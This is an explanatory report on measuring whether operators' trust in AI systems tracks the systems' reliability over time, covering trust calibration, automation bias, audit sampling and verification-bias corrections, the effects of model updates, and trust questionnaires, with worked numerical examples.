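# Measuring whether operators' trust in AI tracks its reliability over time

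## What it means for trust to track reliability

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a machine and how well the machine performs. The idea comes from research on automation in workplaces such as cockpits and control rooms, where designers wanted to help people decide when to let a machine work without intervening. It now applies to operators of AI systems, the people who read a system's outputs or watch its actions and can accept, check, correct or stop them. An operator's trust and the system's performance both change over months of use, but not necessarily together.

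A lawyer in New York who uses a generative AI tool to draft court filings is an operator in this sense. In 2026 the state's court system adopted a policy with a model rule that individual judges may choose to apply. If a judge applies it, the lawyer must review each AI-assisted filing carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases, and her signature certifies that she did. Suppose she has used the tool for six months without trouble and now checks three citations per brief instead of all of them. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the tool fails at legal work, how badly it fails, and how likely someone is to catch the failure before it does harm. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) finds that no body of evidence covers all three for legal AI. Earlier studies of commercial legal research tools found wrong or unsupported answers in 17–33% of queries, but they tested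 particular tools at particular times and did not measure how easy the errors were to spot. The lawyer therefore has to rely mostly on her own six months of experience, which can't tell her how many errors she missed.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

In *Trust in automation*, a review whose terms much later work uses, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a system's output, leaving the system running or not checking it. Reliability is the share of cases of a stated kind, in a stated period, that the system handles correctly, and the number means very little without the kind and the period. Nobody can observe trust directly, as Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles*, but reliance can be recorded.

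Trust influences whether operators rely on a system, but it doesn't determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, and that attitude shapes an intention to rely on it. The intention leads to action only if circumstances allow, including workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill. An operator who trusts a system may have no time to switch it on, while one who doubts it may still approve its output because forty more are waiting for review.

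Clinicians can report less trust in an AI's wrong recommendations and still accept many of them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional patient cases each, with an AI recommendation that was correct for 10 and deliberately wrong for 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it had been right. On average, they rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yet they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680). Overall, they accepted 66% of the recommendations from a system that was right 48% of the time. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true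 acceptance rates may be slightly higher. A system this inaccurate would be unlikely to reach a clinic, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to clinical practice. The more general point is that a trust questionnaire could show clinicians noticing a difference between correct and wrong recommendations that their decisions only partly reflect.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See set out three properties that trust needs if it is to fit what a system can do.

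Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches the AI's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is called overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is called distrust. The same comparison can be made for reliance, which is the operator's behaviour rather than their attitude.

Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is good, trust changes about as much as capability does. For example, an operator correctly expects a system to be right 90% of the time. The system's accuracy then falls to 60%, but the operator's estimate falls only to 87%. Calibration was perfect before the change, but resolution is very poor because trust fell by 3 points when capability fell by 30.

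Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. Functional specificity means having a separate level of trust for each function. The New York lawyer might be right to trust the tool's citations, which she can look up, but wrong to trust that it found every controlling precedent. Williams notes that nothing in a draft shows what it leaves out, so the lawyer would have to redo the research to find the gap. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* reports interviews with doctors who use AI to write up their consultations. One doctor assumed that the tool was accurate in languages the doctor did not speak and so could not check. The doctor could have had good reason to trust the tool in English, but extended that trust to languages in which they had no evidence of its accuracy.

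Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in a system's capability as they happen, including changes caused by the situation. Walker and colleagues therefore argue that a person's experience with a system should be measured by the variety of situations they have met, not by hours or kilometres. A driver who has used a system for thousands of kilometres on wide motorway bends is still a novice at using it in other situations.

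Trust should not change too quickly, though. A system with 95% reliability that handles 20 cases a day will make two or more errors on about one day in four by chance alone. An operator whose trust collapses after each such day is reacting to chance. To track reliability, trust has to follow the underlying rate, which nobody can determine from a handful of cases.

### Misuse, disuse, automation bias and complacency

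Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for failures in how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. It can lead to both misuse and disuse, because an operator left with only the tasks that designers could not automate is badly placed to supervise the automation.

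Lee and See give cases of operators trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 let the autopilot fly the aircraft into a crash without taking manual control. By contrast, operators at paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

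When an operator judges outputs one by one, both failures can be measured as rates. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs the operator accepts, and under-reliance is the share of correct outputs the operator rejects or redoes. The same person can have high rates of both, as the clinicians did.

Automation bias, one route into misuse, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong, even though the contradicting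 evidence was visible in the image. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

Complacency means monitoring a system too little to notice that something is wrong. According to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This suggests that an operator may check the system less in a busy month even if their opinion of it hasn't changed. A complacent attitude also doesn't reliably predict complacent behaviour. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53% of failures, while low scorers caught 19%, when the automation's reliability stayed constant.

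### Two operators with the same approval rate

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs in a month, 900 right and 100 wrong. Operators A and B each accept 900 outputs and reject 100. A rejects the 100 wrong ones, while B rejects 100 at random, on average 90 right and 10 wrong.

Operators A and B both approve 90% of outputs, which equals the system's reliability, and a manager who saw only that figure would call both well calibrated. But A catches all 100 errors, while B catches only 10, so B's catch rate, the share of errors that the operator detects and stops, is 10%. B's residual failure rate, the share of all cases in which the system errs and the operator misses it, is 9%, compared with 10% if there were no operator. B rejects 90 correct outputs in achieving that reduction of one percentage point.

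A has discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, and B has none. (Signal detection theory provides the usual measures of it.) Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two components formally. They look at cases where the operator's own first answer differs from the system's, and define the reliance level, γ, as the probability that the operator then sides with the system. Write R for the best expected score anyone could reach with the information available, R(γ) for the best score anyone could reach at that reliance level, and P for the operator's actual score. Let Δ be the amount by which R exceeds the better of the system alone and the human alone. Then:

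- reliance loss = (R − R(γ)) / Δ
- discrimination loss = (R(γ) − P) / Δ

To apply these terms to B, suppose the 1,000 outputs are yes-or-no answers that B at first disagreed with, so that rejecting one means submitting the opposite. Suppose also that the case files contain enough information to settle every case. R is then 100%, the system alone scores 90%, and Δ is 10 points. B keeps 810 right answers and overturns 10 wrong ones, for a score of 82%, which is lower than the 90% B would have scored by accepting everything. The reliance loss is zero, because someone who accepted 90% of the answers, as B did, could have scored 100%. The discrimination loss is B's 18-point shortfall from R divided by Δ, or 1.8.

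Guo and colleagues define "over-reliance" as siding with the system more often than an ideal decision-maker would, and by that definition B does not over-rely. For safety purposes, it is more useful to define over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs the operator accepts, since this measures how many errors get past the operator. Under this second definition, zero over-reliance may be impossible, because in Guo and colleagues' framework even an ideal decision-maker accepts a wrong output when nothing in the case reveals the error.

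### Why one reading cannot show tracking

Suppose an update cuts the system's reliability to 70%. A still rejects every incorrect output and no others, while B still rejects one in ten outputs at random.

| | Approval rate | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A, system right 90% | 90% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% |
| Operator B, system right 90% | 90% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 9% |
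| Operator A, system right 70% | 70% | 0 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 0% |
| Operator B, system right 70% | 90% | 270 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 27% |

B's match with the system in the first month was a coincidence. Tracking is a relation between changes in trust and changes in reliability, so measuring it takes at least two periods in which reliability differed. If the system had stayed at 90% all year, an operator whose approvals follow its reliability and an operator who habitually approves nine in ten outputs would have had the same approval rates. It also isn't enough for the overall approval rate to track reliability. A third operator who heard that the update had gone badly might start rejecting 30% of outputs at random. Their approval rate would fall to 70%, exactly matching the system's reliability, but 210 of the 300 errors would still get through.

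The table also shows why a claim of calibration needs evidence about the system that does not come from the operator. B's log shows a 90% approval rate in both months and counts every error B missed as a success. Anyone who took approvals as a sign of quality would conclude that the update had changed nothing. Each period needs a new reliability figure from another source, such as an audit or later outcomes. According to Williams, the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI follows similar reasoning, in that a lawyer may verify less where prior testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

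Research on trust has often not measured the system's reliability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 that compared people's trust with what the system could do. None of the 96 took place in the field. They left out studies that only showed trust rising after an explanation, because it is impossible to tell whether the rise was appropriate without knowing the system's ability.

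Exposure alone also doesn't seem to bring trust into line with reliability, at least not quickly. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 members of the British public each judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, and the participants' calibration did not improve over the course of the task. Fifteen cases without professional stakes are weak evidence about how a supervisor's trust would change over a first year. Over longer periods, the worry is that the gap between trust and reliability widens. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between actual reliance and the reliance that independent evidence would warrant. It proposes that each satisfactory interaction slightly increases reliance, while severe failures are too rare to reverse the increase. Testing this hypothesis requires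 repeated measurement over time.

### Whether trust is the right thing to calibrate

Some researchers think calibrating trust is the wrong aim. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They think research should measure appropriate reliance directly, by testing whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. They are right that appropriate reliance, rather than any trust score, protects people from the system's errors. Choudhury and colleagues' experiment with clinicians shows how poorly trust scores can match behaviour.

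Trust is still worth measuring because it helps explain operators' behaviour. Operators often cannot tell which outputs are wrong without checking, so they must decide how much to check before they know. That decision depends on their trust, meaning their general expectation about the system. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when full understanding is impractical. Measuring trust also helps explain why checking changes over time. If checking falls while trust stays level, workload is a more likely cause than overconfidence, and retraining the operator would probably not help.

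In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a deeper objection that also applies to much work on appropriate reliance. Calibration assumes that someone can tell which outputs were correct and that the standard of correctness doesn't change. They accept this assumption for well-defined problems but reject it for open-ended ones, where the goals may be unsettled and the AI's advice may change them. The objection seems sound, and it limits where anyone can claim that trust is calibrated. A third party can look up whether a case cited by a legal AI tool exists, but may never be able to determine whether the tool proposed the right strategy for the client, in which case there is no reliability figure to compare with the lawyer's trust.

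## Estimating how reliable the AI actually is in each period

Nobody verifies most of an AI system's outputs, even when a third party could determine whether they were right. The organisation using the system therefore has to estimate the system's reliability in each period from a sample of its real work. A developer's benchmark score is a poor substitute because the benchmark's cases are not the ones the operator sees.

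### Defining an error and dividing the cases

Reviewers need a written definition of an error before they look at any outputs, and they need a severity scale. Without the scale, an operator who catches 300 typing mistakes and misses 5 wrong drug doses has a catch rate of 98%, which is accurate but doesn't reflect how serious the missed errors are.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, and OpenAI used such a scale to study AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), independent physicians rated each visit from 1 to 5 on history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment. A rating of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error, and the physicians could consult reference examples of every rating. They rated the clinicians' care rather than the tool's warnings, but the same procedure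 would work for AI outputs.

The organisation should also estimate reliability separately for each type of case. If a system gets 2% of 9,000 routine cases and 21.5% of 1,000 complex ones wrong, it makes 395 errors in 10,000 cases, or about 4%. If the next month brings 8,000 routine cases and 2,000 complex ones, the overall error rate rises to 5.9% although the system hasn't changed. An operator whose trust stays level for each type of case is tracking reliability correctly, but would appear not to be if their trust were compared with the overall rate.

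### Drawing the audit sample

The sample must be random and include outputs that the operator accepted, because those contain every error the operator missed. Penda and OpenAI drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and gave them to 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI tool or what the study was about. Two physicians independently rated about a quarter of the visits, so the researchers could measure how often physicians disagreed.

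Reviewers auditing AI outputs should not know which ones the operator accepted, since they may be inclined to agree with a colleague's approval. Accepted and rejected outputs also need the same standard of review. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a test looks better than it is when researchers check its positive results against a superior standard and its negative results against a different one. In its example, a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the definitive X-ray of the arteries. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Treating an accepted AI output as correct because nobody has complained about it is a similar shortcut.

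Later outcomes can also mislead because the operator's response may change them. If an AI warns that a patient will deteriorate and the doctor acts in time, the patient stays well and the warning looks false. Penda partly avoided this problem by running AI Consult in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access to it. The tool logged its warnings but showed them to nobody, so they could not affect what happened next. Shadow mode is practical before deployment or during a staged rollout, but harder to justify once the organisation believes the warnings help.

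### Verification bias

Many organisations review only the outputs that an operator overrode or found suspicious. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. It arises when the chance of checking a case depends on the test result being evaluated.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which a clinic scans 500 patients for cancer and 100 have abnormal scans. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But most patients with normal scans never had a biopsy, and some of them presumably have cancer too.

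The usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that the unchecked cases in each group resemble the checked ones. To apply it to an AI's operator, treat an override as the abnormal scan and an error by the AI as the cancer. Write N₁ for the number of outputs the operator overrode and N₀ for the number accepted, and write e₁ and e₀ for the shares of reviewed outputs in each group that were wrong. Then:

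- catch rate = N₁e₁ / (N₁e₁ + N₀e₀)

In the cancer example, N₁e₁ is 100 × 50/75, or about 67, and N₀e₀ is 400 × 5/40, or 50. The scan therefore catches 67 of 117 cancers, which is 57% rather than 91%.

Weighting each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked gives the same answer, with each of the 40 biopsied patients with a normal scan standing for ten. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) explains when this works. The chance of being checked may depend on recorded facts, such as the test result or the patient's age, but not on anything unrecorded that is related to the true answer. If reviewers pick out accepted outputs that "looked odd", their sample probably contains more errors than the rest, and weighting multiplies the excess errors. Analysts then have to assume a range for how much more likely wrong outputs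 were to be checked, and report the resulting upper and lower limits. A random draw avoids this problem because the auditor sets the chance of checking in advance.

### An audit of 10,000 outputs

Suppose an operator handles 10,000 outputs in a month and overrides 500. Reviewers examine all 500 and find 300 wrong. They also examine a random 500 of the 9,500 accepted outputs and find 5 wrong.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Found wrong | Weight of each | Estimated errors |
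|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 500 | 500 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Accepted | 9,500 | 500 | 5 | 19 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 305 | | 395 |

The system's error rate is about 4%, and the operator missed 95 of 395 errors, an over-reliance rate of about 24%. Pooling the 1,000 reviews without weights would give an error rate of about 30% and make it appear that the operator missed only 5 of 305 errors, or 1.6%. Reviewing only the overrides would reveal no missed errors.

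These estimates are uncertain, especially the one for over-reliance. By the standard exact method, 5 errors in a random 500 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3% for the true rate. That means between 31 and 220 missed errors, and over-reliance of about 9% to 42%. The system's overall error rate is much better determined, at 3.3% to 5.2%, because the 300 errors among the overrides are a complete count. An audit can therefore be precise enough to measure the system's error rate but far too imprecise to measure the operator's over-reliance. A rise in estimated over-reliance from 24% to 35% the next month could easily be chance.

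The estimate of over-reliance depends on only five cases. Cronin and Vickers show how much a single case can change such estimates. In a variant of their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected catch rate from 77% to 87%. Weighting removes the bias but doesn't add the missing information.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) works out the statistics of this design for algorithms that search health records. Reviewers read the chart of every patient the algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest, and a formula gives the sample size needed for a chosen precision. By that formula, estimating the 1% error rate among accepted outputs here to within half a percentage point takes about 1,300 reviews. Even with that many reviews, over-reliance could be anywhere from 14% to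 32%.

An organisation that can't review 1,300 outputs a month can review a larger share of the accepted outputs that seem most likely to be wrong, provided it records each risk group's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, this improved precision when missed cases clustered in particular risk groups but helped little when the risk scores were weak.

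Their method also assumes that reviewers are always right, which matters a great deal when errors are rare. A reviewer who wrongly faults 1 in 100 correct outputs would report about 5 errors in a sample of 500 that contained none. In the example, those 5 would account for the entire estimate of missed errors. A second reviewer should therefore check every fault reported among the accepted outputs, and also some of the outputs the first reviewer passed, since reviewers miss errors too.

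### When the audit finds no errors

If the reviewers had found no errors in the 500 accepted outputs, the estimate of missed errors would be zero, but the true number could be higher. When a fraction p of outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate, which is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

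For 500 cases, the limit is 0.6%, or 57 errors among the 9,500 accepted outputs. Since the operator caught another 300 errors, over-reliance could still be as high as 16% (57 of 357 errors). To show that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 random cases without finding an error, and most audit budgets don't cover that many.

The limit also covers only errors that the reviewers would have recognised. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns readers of drug trials that report no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

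### How updates break the series

A reliability figure applies to the version of the system that produced the audited outputs. If a mid-month update moves the error rate from 2% to 6%, the month's average of 4% matches neither version. An organisation should record the version with every output. When the version changes, it should re-test the system and start a new series of estimates.

The model's name isn't enough to identify the version. In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to three product changes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to write less. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, customers who used the models directly through its API were unaffected. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish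 from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. If a customer had logged only the model's name, the log would have shown the same entry before and after each change.

Providers can also change the model behind an API without changing the address that customers' software calls, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out. Customers can watch for this cheaply with the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words and can detect a change as small as one step of further training. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. Detecting a change also doesn't show whether the system became less reliable, so the organisation would still need a new audit.

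An update can make an AI more reliable overall but more dangerous to rely on. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who has learned over a year that a 95% accurate system is dependable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate system that makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it for them. The researchers tested the idea with online workers, who judged 150 objects with an AI's help. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they chose to have the answer computed. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the new version made errors where the old one had been right, teams did worse than they would have without the update, because workers had to relearn when to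 trust the AI.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the share of right answers lost when small open-weight language models were updated. When Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro rose by 8.2 percentage points, but the new model missed 274 of the 999 questions that the old one had answered correctly. On school mathematics problems, it lost only 45 of 1,075. The models answered MMLU-Pro without working through the questions first, and the losses were concentrated where the old model had been unsure, so many of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. The 27% loss shouldn't be applied to today's leading models. Still, the losses weren't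 visible in the test scores alone, and no single signal that Sheng and Lu tried, including the model's own confidence, predicted them well across tasks and updates. An organisation can measure them directly by running both versions on cases it has already audited.

Operators may not notice any of this. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting the AI after an update made it perform worse.

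### When the truth arrives late or stays in dispute

For some tasks, it takes months or years to find out whether the AI was right. Breast screening misses some cancers that are then diagnosed before the next screening appointment, known as interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions of a mammography AI on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Anyone who judged the update only by the cancers found at screening would have concluded that the AI had become more reliable at finding cancer in general. The results for interval cancers, which matter most for knowing what an AI might add to human readers, don't support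 that conclusion.

Delay also makes recent months look better than they were, because some of their errors have not been found yet. An organisation should assign each error to the month of the output, not the month of discovery, and compare months after equal follow-up. January's figure after six months is comparable with February's after six months, but not with June's after one. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) defines miscalibration as the total reward a team lost by not making the best decision each time. This measure is also subject to delay, because nobody can compute it until the best decision in every case is known.

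Waiting for later outcomes doesn't always show whether an earlier judgment was wrong. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women who later had interval cancers. They judged that 8 of the cancers had been missed, 19 had shown minimal signs, and 19 had not been visible. The number of errors ranges from 8 to 27, depending on how many of the cancers with minimal signs are counted as missed.

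Automated tests can also overstate how reliable coding agents are. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, some because the code did not work and others because of its style. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, even though the projects had merged all of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that automated tests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution.

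A 4% error rate means little if reviewers also reject a third of the human work that their own projects once accepted. METR therefore expressed the agents' results as a percentage of the 68% acceptance rate for human work. An organisation can do the same by mixing previously approved human work into its audits. It can also report functional failures separately from complaints about style, on which reviewers are more likely to differ.

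For long agent tasks, auditors also have to decide what counts as one case. An agent that takes 200 actions and wrongly deletes a file in one of them has a 0.5% error rate by action and a 100% error rate by task. If it then restores the file and finishes the job, a reviewer who checks only the final result will record no error. If the operator's job is to stop harmful actions, the audit has to sample actions as well as results.

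## Asking operators how much they trust the system

Most researchers use a questionnaire to find out how reliable operators think a system is. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it this way. Dozens of questionnaires already exist, but Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, complain that newcomers to the field often write their own without validating them.

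### The Jian, Bisantz and Drury checklist

The most widely used questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which appeared as a journal article in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12 ratings.

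The checklist came from a study of vocabulary, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). In it, 120 people rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust, and another 30 people judged how similar 30 of those words were to one another. The researchers sorted the words into clusters and wrote a statement for each. For example, they wrote "The system is deceptive" for a cluster that included "lie", "betray" and "phony". Nobody in these experiments rated a system they had used. Jian and colleagues wrote that the scale still needed validating, and proposed changing a system's quality to see whether ratings and reliance changed with it.

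Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust ratings change with an AI's behavior. They showed 1,485 US residents two short videos each, one of an AI behaving well and one of an AI behaving badly. In the chatbot videos, the AI either answered simple questions correctly or made mistakes such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The average trust score was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, so the checklist can clearly distinguish a system that works well from one that makes obvious mistakes. Operators are more likely to face a smaller change, such as a fall from 96% to 90% reliability, and the experiment didn't test whether the scores would drop in that case.

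The 12 items also fit together poorly as a single scale. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is good, a one-score model reached 0.887 and a model with separate trust and distrust scores reached 0.952. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the five distrust items and the seven trust items separately. The two-score model still missed the usual threshold on another index of fit.

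Another criticism is that answers to the original checklist skew positive, as Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*. They also found that at least 100 reports had used that version unaltered. The order of the items is a plausible cause, since someone who has just denied that a system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may rate it more favourably on the items that follow. An organisation starting a new survey can shuffle the items for each operator. One that has already collected a year of answers in the original order should probably keep it, because a constant bias largely cancels out when managers compare the same operators' scores over time, though not when they compare a score with a fixed pass mark.

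### Shorter questionnaires

The full twelve-item scale is long for weekly use. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) introduces a three-item version, the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS). One item is "I can trust the AI assistant", and the other two cover confidence in the assistant and its reliability. The score is the average of the three ratings, each from 1 to 7. In two online experiments with 362 Americans in total, people read about a virtual assistant and then completed either the short or the full version. On both versions, scores were higher for an assistant that performed well than for one that performed badly. The two versions also predicted people's stated intention to follow the assistant's recommendations about equally well.

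These participants were reading a description, though, and an intention to follow an imaginary assistant is weak evidence of what an operator will do at work. The three items are also nearly the same question. Their internal consistency of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, so the second and third add little information to the first.

TOAST, the Trust of Automated Systems Test, is a broader questionnaire that Wojton, Porter and colleagues introduced in 2020. People rate their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. Four statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". In military-affiliated and civilian samples, the two sets of items formed separate factors and predicted scores on related questionnaires. The understanding items could help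 identify operators who feel they don't understand the system, but not those who wrongly believe they know its limits.

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, compared TOAST scores with people's actual choices. They had 294 online workers sort bullets from empty casings with an automated helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. In the first stage, the workers could take over any single decision. After that stage, TOAST scores had fallen among workers with the 60% helper and had not changed significantly among those with the 90% helper, which is roughly what we would expect if trust tracked reliability.

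In the next stage, workers had to hand over or keep four decisions at a time, and the penalty for an error varied from 1 to 100 points. Porter and Fealing measured how much each person's choices depended on the penalty, and found that this had almost no correlation with the person's TOAST score (−0.03). With 294 people, a true correlation stronger than about 0.15 in either direction is unlikely. However, this only measures how people respond to stakes, so TOAST might still predict how often they rely on a system overall.

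Trust scores also fell during the second stage for both helpers, although neither had become less accurate. Porter and Fealing could not tell whether this was because people had lost case-by-case control or because of what they saw of the helper's performance. Either way, a falling trust score doesn't show that the system has got worse.

### Single ratings during work

Some researchers ask one question repeatedly while people work. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people completed 40 memory tests with an automated aid and marked their trust on a line after each test. In *The more you know* (2019), Kraus measured drivers' trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives, some of which included a malfunction. Unlike an end-of-month questionnaire, frequent ratings can show when trust changed and what had just happened.

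However, luck affects operators' trust ratings. In the memory experiment, a failure by the aid reduced trust more if the person's final answer was also wrong. An operator who happens to catch an error may therefore report more trust than one who misses the same error, even though the system performed the same for both.

Asking operators about their trust can also change the behaviour the organisation wants to measure. Torner (2023), in *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance*, had 118 people identify drones in images with automated decision aids, and varied how often they rated their trust. Rating trust during the task increased their reliance on the aid and raised the trust they reported afterwards, but did not affect their response times. Perhaps people who have just said they trust a system find it awkward to reject its next answer.

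Torner suggests that such ratings might be useful for calibrating reliance, but not for research that needs to leave reliance undisturbed. Using them for calibration seems right only for operators who rely on a system too little. Increasing reliance is harmful when an operator already accepts too many wrong outputs. In a study of change over months, a survey that increases reliance could also produce the drift it was meant to detect. An organisation can check for this by randomly choosing which operators to survey each month and comparing how often surveyed and unsurveyed operators accept wrong outputs.

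### Why a trust score can't be compared with reliability

The good chatbot in Scharowski and colleagues' videos gave correct answers, and viewers gave it an average trust score of 4.57 out of 7. It's impossible to say whether they trusted it too little. The score is 60% of the way up the scale, but there is no basis for matching that to a system that is right 60% of the time. The score also depends on the scoring method, since combining the same viewers' trust ratings with their reversed distrust ratings gives 5.04.

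As Kohn and colleagues point out, trust ratings are ordinal. A 6 means more trust than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 2 to 3, and one operator's 5 may be another's 6. At best, an organisation can see whether trust scores and reliability move in the same direction, but it can't measure the mismatch by subtracting one from the other.

A forecast solves this problem. The operator answers a question such as "Of the system's next 100 summaries of routine cases, how many do you expect to be correct before you make any changes?" The answer, E, is in the same unit as reliability. If R is the audited number of correct outputs per 100 for the same type of case, then:

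- calibration gap = E − R
- responsiveness = (change in E) / (change in R)

A positive gap means that the operator expects too much. Responsiveness is 1 if expectations move exactly as much as reliability, and 0 if they don't move at all. It is only worth calculating when reliability has changed by more than the audit's margin of error. Suppose an update makes a system less reliable between spring and autumn:

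| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| S-TIAS score (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Expected correct in next 100 (E) | 96 | 94 |
| Audited correct per 100 (R) | 96 | 88 |
| Calibration gap | 0 | 6 |

The S-TIAS score shows that trust fell slightly. The operator's forecast shows that it fell only a quarter as much as it should have. The operator now expects 6 errors per 100, but the system makes 12.

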